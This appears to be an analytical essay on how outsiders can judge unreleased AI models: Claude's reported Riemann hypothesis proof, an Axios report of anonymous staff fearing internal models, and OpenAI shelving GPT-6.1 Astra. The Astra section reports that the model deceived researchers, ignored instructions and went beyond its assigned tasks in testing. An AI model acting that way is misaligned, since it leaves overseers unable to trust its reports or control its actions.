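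For a few days, people inside Anthropic knew more than these forecasters could. Alpöge made the discovery late on the Sunday before the announcement, then told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Investors who bought shares on Thursday judged Claude without knowing about its most impressive result.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used. The result could have cost anywhere from thousands of dollars to many millions, and nobody could tell which from the proof. The cost matters less to a mathematician than to somebody wondering when ordinary customers will be able to do similar work.

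Anthropic was more open about an earlier result. In August 2026 it asked an unreleased Claude model to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the points the hypothesis concerns satisfy it, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model wrote 31 million tokens in two sessions and tried 650 ideas that did not work. At the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.2's output, that much text would cost about $1,240. This gives outsiders a rough estimate, though it leaves out the cost of the text the model read, and the research model may have been more expensive to run.

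Anthropic added in August that it did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. It may well have been right about those techniques, since Alpöge's timeline starts from a different idea, which OpenAI announced on 6 October. But a reader who took the remark as a forecast about Claude would have been wrong three months later. A developer's staff have a great advantage over outsiders because they know what their model has already done, but they can still be surprised by its later results.

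The August failure is also the best available clue to how much Alpöge contributed. Claude seems to have worked mostly alone that time, and Anthropic describes its progress as an unintended by-product of the original request. Claude succeeded in the autumn, when an expert guided it. The expert's guidance is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic may also have improved the model or used far more computing power, and OpenAI's idea was not yet public in August.

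Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a system with human-level general intelligence would not have needed a guide. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit. He writes that he steered the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The two accounts are compatible, because choosing a promising approach and carrying it through are different tasks, and the proof may have needed exceptional work on both. Marcus is right that the result does not show what Claude can do without a mathematician like Alpöge, although no mathematician had proved the hypothesis before Claude helped.

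Less famous results are better evidence of what an unreleased model can do with little help. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results at once. Torres, summarising Quanta's reporting, puts the number at 377 and says most of them came from a single prompt, so the human share must have been small. But readers would also need to know how many problems OpenAI tried. A mathematician could reasonably expect the model to solve the next problem if it had solved 377 out of 500, but not if it had solved 377 out of 50,000, even though the published proofs would be just as good.

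This kind of selection is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign, so people didn't choose it only after a model had solved it. There may have been many failed attempts, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but those are evidence about how reliably a model could repeat the result, not about whether a model could achieve it at all.

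The model's ability outside mathematics is much harder to judge. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to anything that can definitely be tested, including, unfortunately, the work of improving AI. Williams thinks it possible that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a computer can check a model's proof at every step and give it feedback, and can measure whether a training program runs faster, but can't check whether guests will enjoy a seating plan. People who assume that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be good at every easier job are making the same mistake as Dreyfuss and Raux's volunteers.

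### More than two dozen unnamed sources

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. According to the article's more than two dozen sources, people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

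This report contains separate claims about ability and safety. A model can be unsafe to release because it is extremely capable, because it behaves badly, or for both reasons. Readers therefore can't tell how capable a model is just from an employee's statement that it should stay inside the company.

The claim about ability has some outside support. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased model. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) gives another example, OpenAI's September result on fluids, which also came from an unreleased model. Both results suggest that the companies' private models are well ahead in mathematics, but they don't show this for the other fields the sources mentioned, such as cybersecurity and AI research.

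Axios does not name its sources, so readers cannot tell whether a given remark came from someone who had tested the model for a month or from someone in another department. Mills presumably knows who the sources are and what work they do. Axios has good reason to keep them anonymous, because employees who describe an unreleased model to a reporter risk losing their jobs, and few would talk if they had to be named.

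The article's descriptions of its sources don't establish whether they had used the models. It calls some "familiar with the internal debates", which a person can be without having used the models. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies. The article credits others with direct knowledge of the implications of releasing the models, which is puzzling because the release has not happened and its implications are a forecast. Someone who has worked with both the public and the private model can compare them well, but has much less of an advantage in predicting what millions of strangers would do with the private one.

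Employees of a company whose value depends on selling new models would probably lose money if it stopped releasing them. To that extent, they were speaking against their interests, which makes their worry more credible. But several told Axios that they feared executives would put profits before safety, so they may also have wanted to put public pressure on those executives. Calling a company's secret models too powerful to release is also a way of praising them, as critics said about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview.

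More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but how much their agreement counts depends on where each of them got the information. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and thinks one source's statement doubles the odds that a claim is true. If 24 sources each relied on separate evidence, the combined odds would be almost 17 million to one. If all 24 were repeating what a single team had told them, the odds would still be two to one. Colleagues who read the same messages and eat lunch together are somewhere in between, probably nearer the low end.

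The number of sources also doesn't show how common the view is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees in total, 25 sources would be 0.25% of the staff, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. The sources may be right that many of their colleagues agree, but their second-hand reports are weaker evidence than a survey would be.

Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. This disagreement makes it less likely that a group of activists had agreed on a story beforehand. Axios's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", is also stronger than the article, because the sources who expect a solution presumably think the models could be released eventually.

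OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back a model even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted by Axios, disputed that the internal models are much more powerful. This is only weak evidence that they are, because neither company has much reason to deny a claim that makes its technology look impressive.

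Some early claims about Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when Anthropic looked into them, which is a reason for caution about insiders' first impressions. Insiders' claims would be easier to judge later if they were specific, for example that a model completes a certain kind of week-long project in seven out of ten attempts. A company could go further and publish a hash of its internal test results before releasing a model, as Anthropic did with its vulnerability reports, then reveal the results at release so that outsiders could see whether the insiders had been right.

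### The model that OpenAI held back

A company's decisions about a model can be more informative than its employees' statements. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times also reported the story (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

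An outsider can use Bayes' rule to estimate whether a company shelved a model because of a safety problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that tests of a new model reveal a serious safety problem. If the company shelves half of the models with such a problem and only 5% of the others, learning that it has shelved one raises the probability of a serious problem to 71%. But companies also drop models because they cost too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready. If the company shelves 20% of the models without a serious safety problem for such reasons, the probability rises only to 38%.

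Two things make the first figure more plausible here. First, OpenAI gave an unflattering reason. A company using a safety concern to hide a disappointing model would do better to call the model too powerful than to let people read that it lies. Second, the decision came at a bad time commercially, two days before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which equalled GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

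Still, OpenAI gave up perhaps only a month or two with a better flagship. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so it had plenty to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision shows that somebody took the test results seriously, but it does not show what the company would do if it stood to lose a year's revenue.

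OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is poor evidence of the model's abilities. Gangwar writes that people expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, and it may have been. But OpenAI's stated reason was the model's conduct, and a model only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra could have failed the same tests.

OpenAI's rules have since become more formal. *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before the public can use a model, in addition to the one before staff can. The company now also writes safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe. Outsiders don't see most of this. If every model they heard about had passed, they might fairly suspect that the reviewers never refuse one. At least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is known to have been refused, although that happened before the document.

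Stricter reviews also change what outsiders can learn from a release. OpenAI says its requirements are slowing releases, and researchers keep improving the next model while the current one waits for approval. If internal models follow the trend in METR's 80% time horizon, an internal model eight months ahead of the public one can handle tasks nearly four times as long. People who judge a company by its best public model will then underrate what it has, by a wider margin the more careful the company is about releases.
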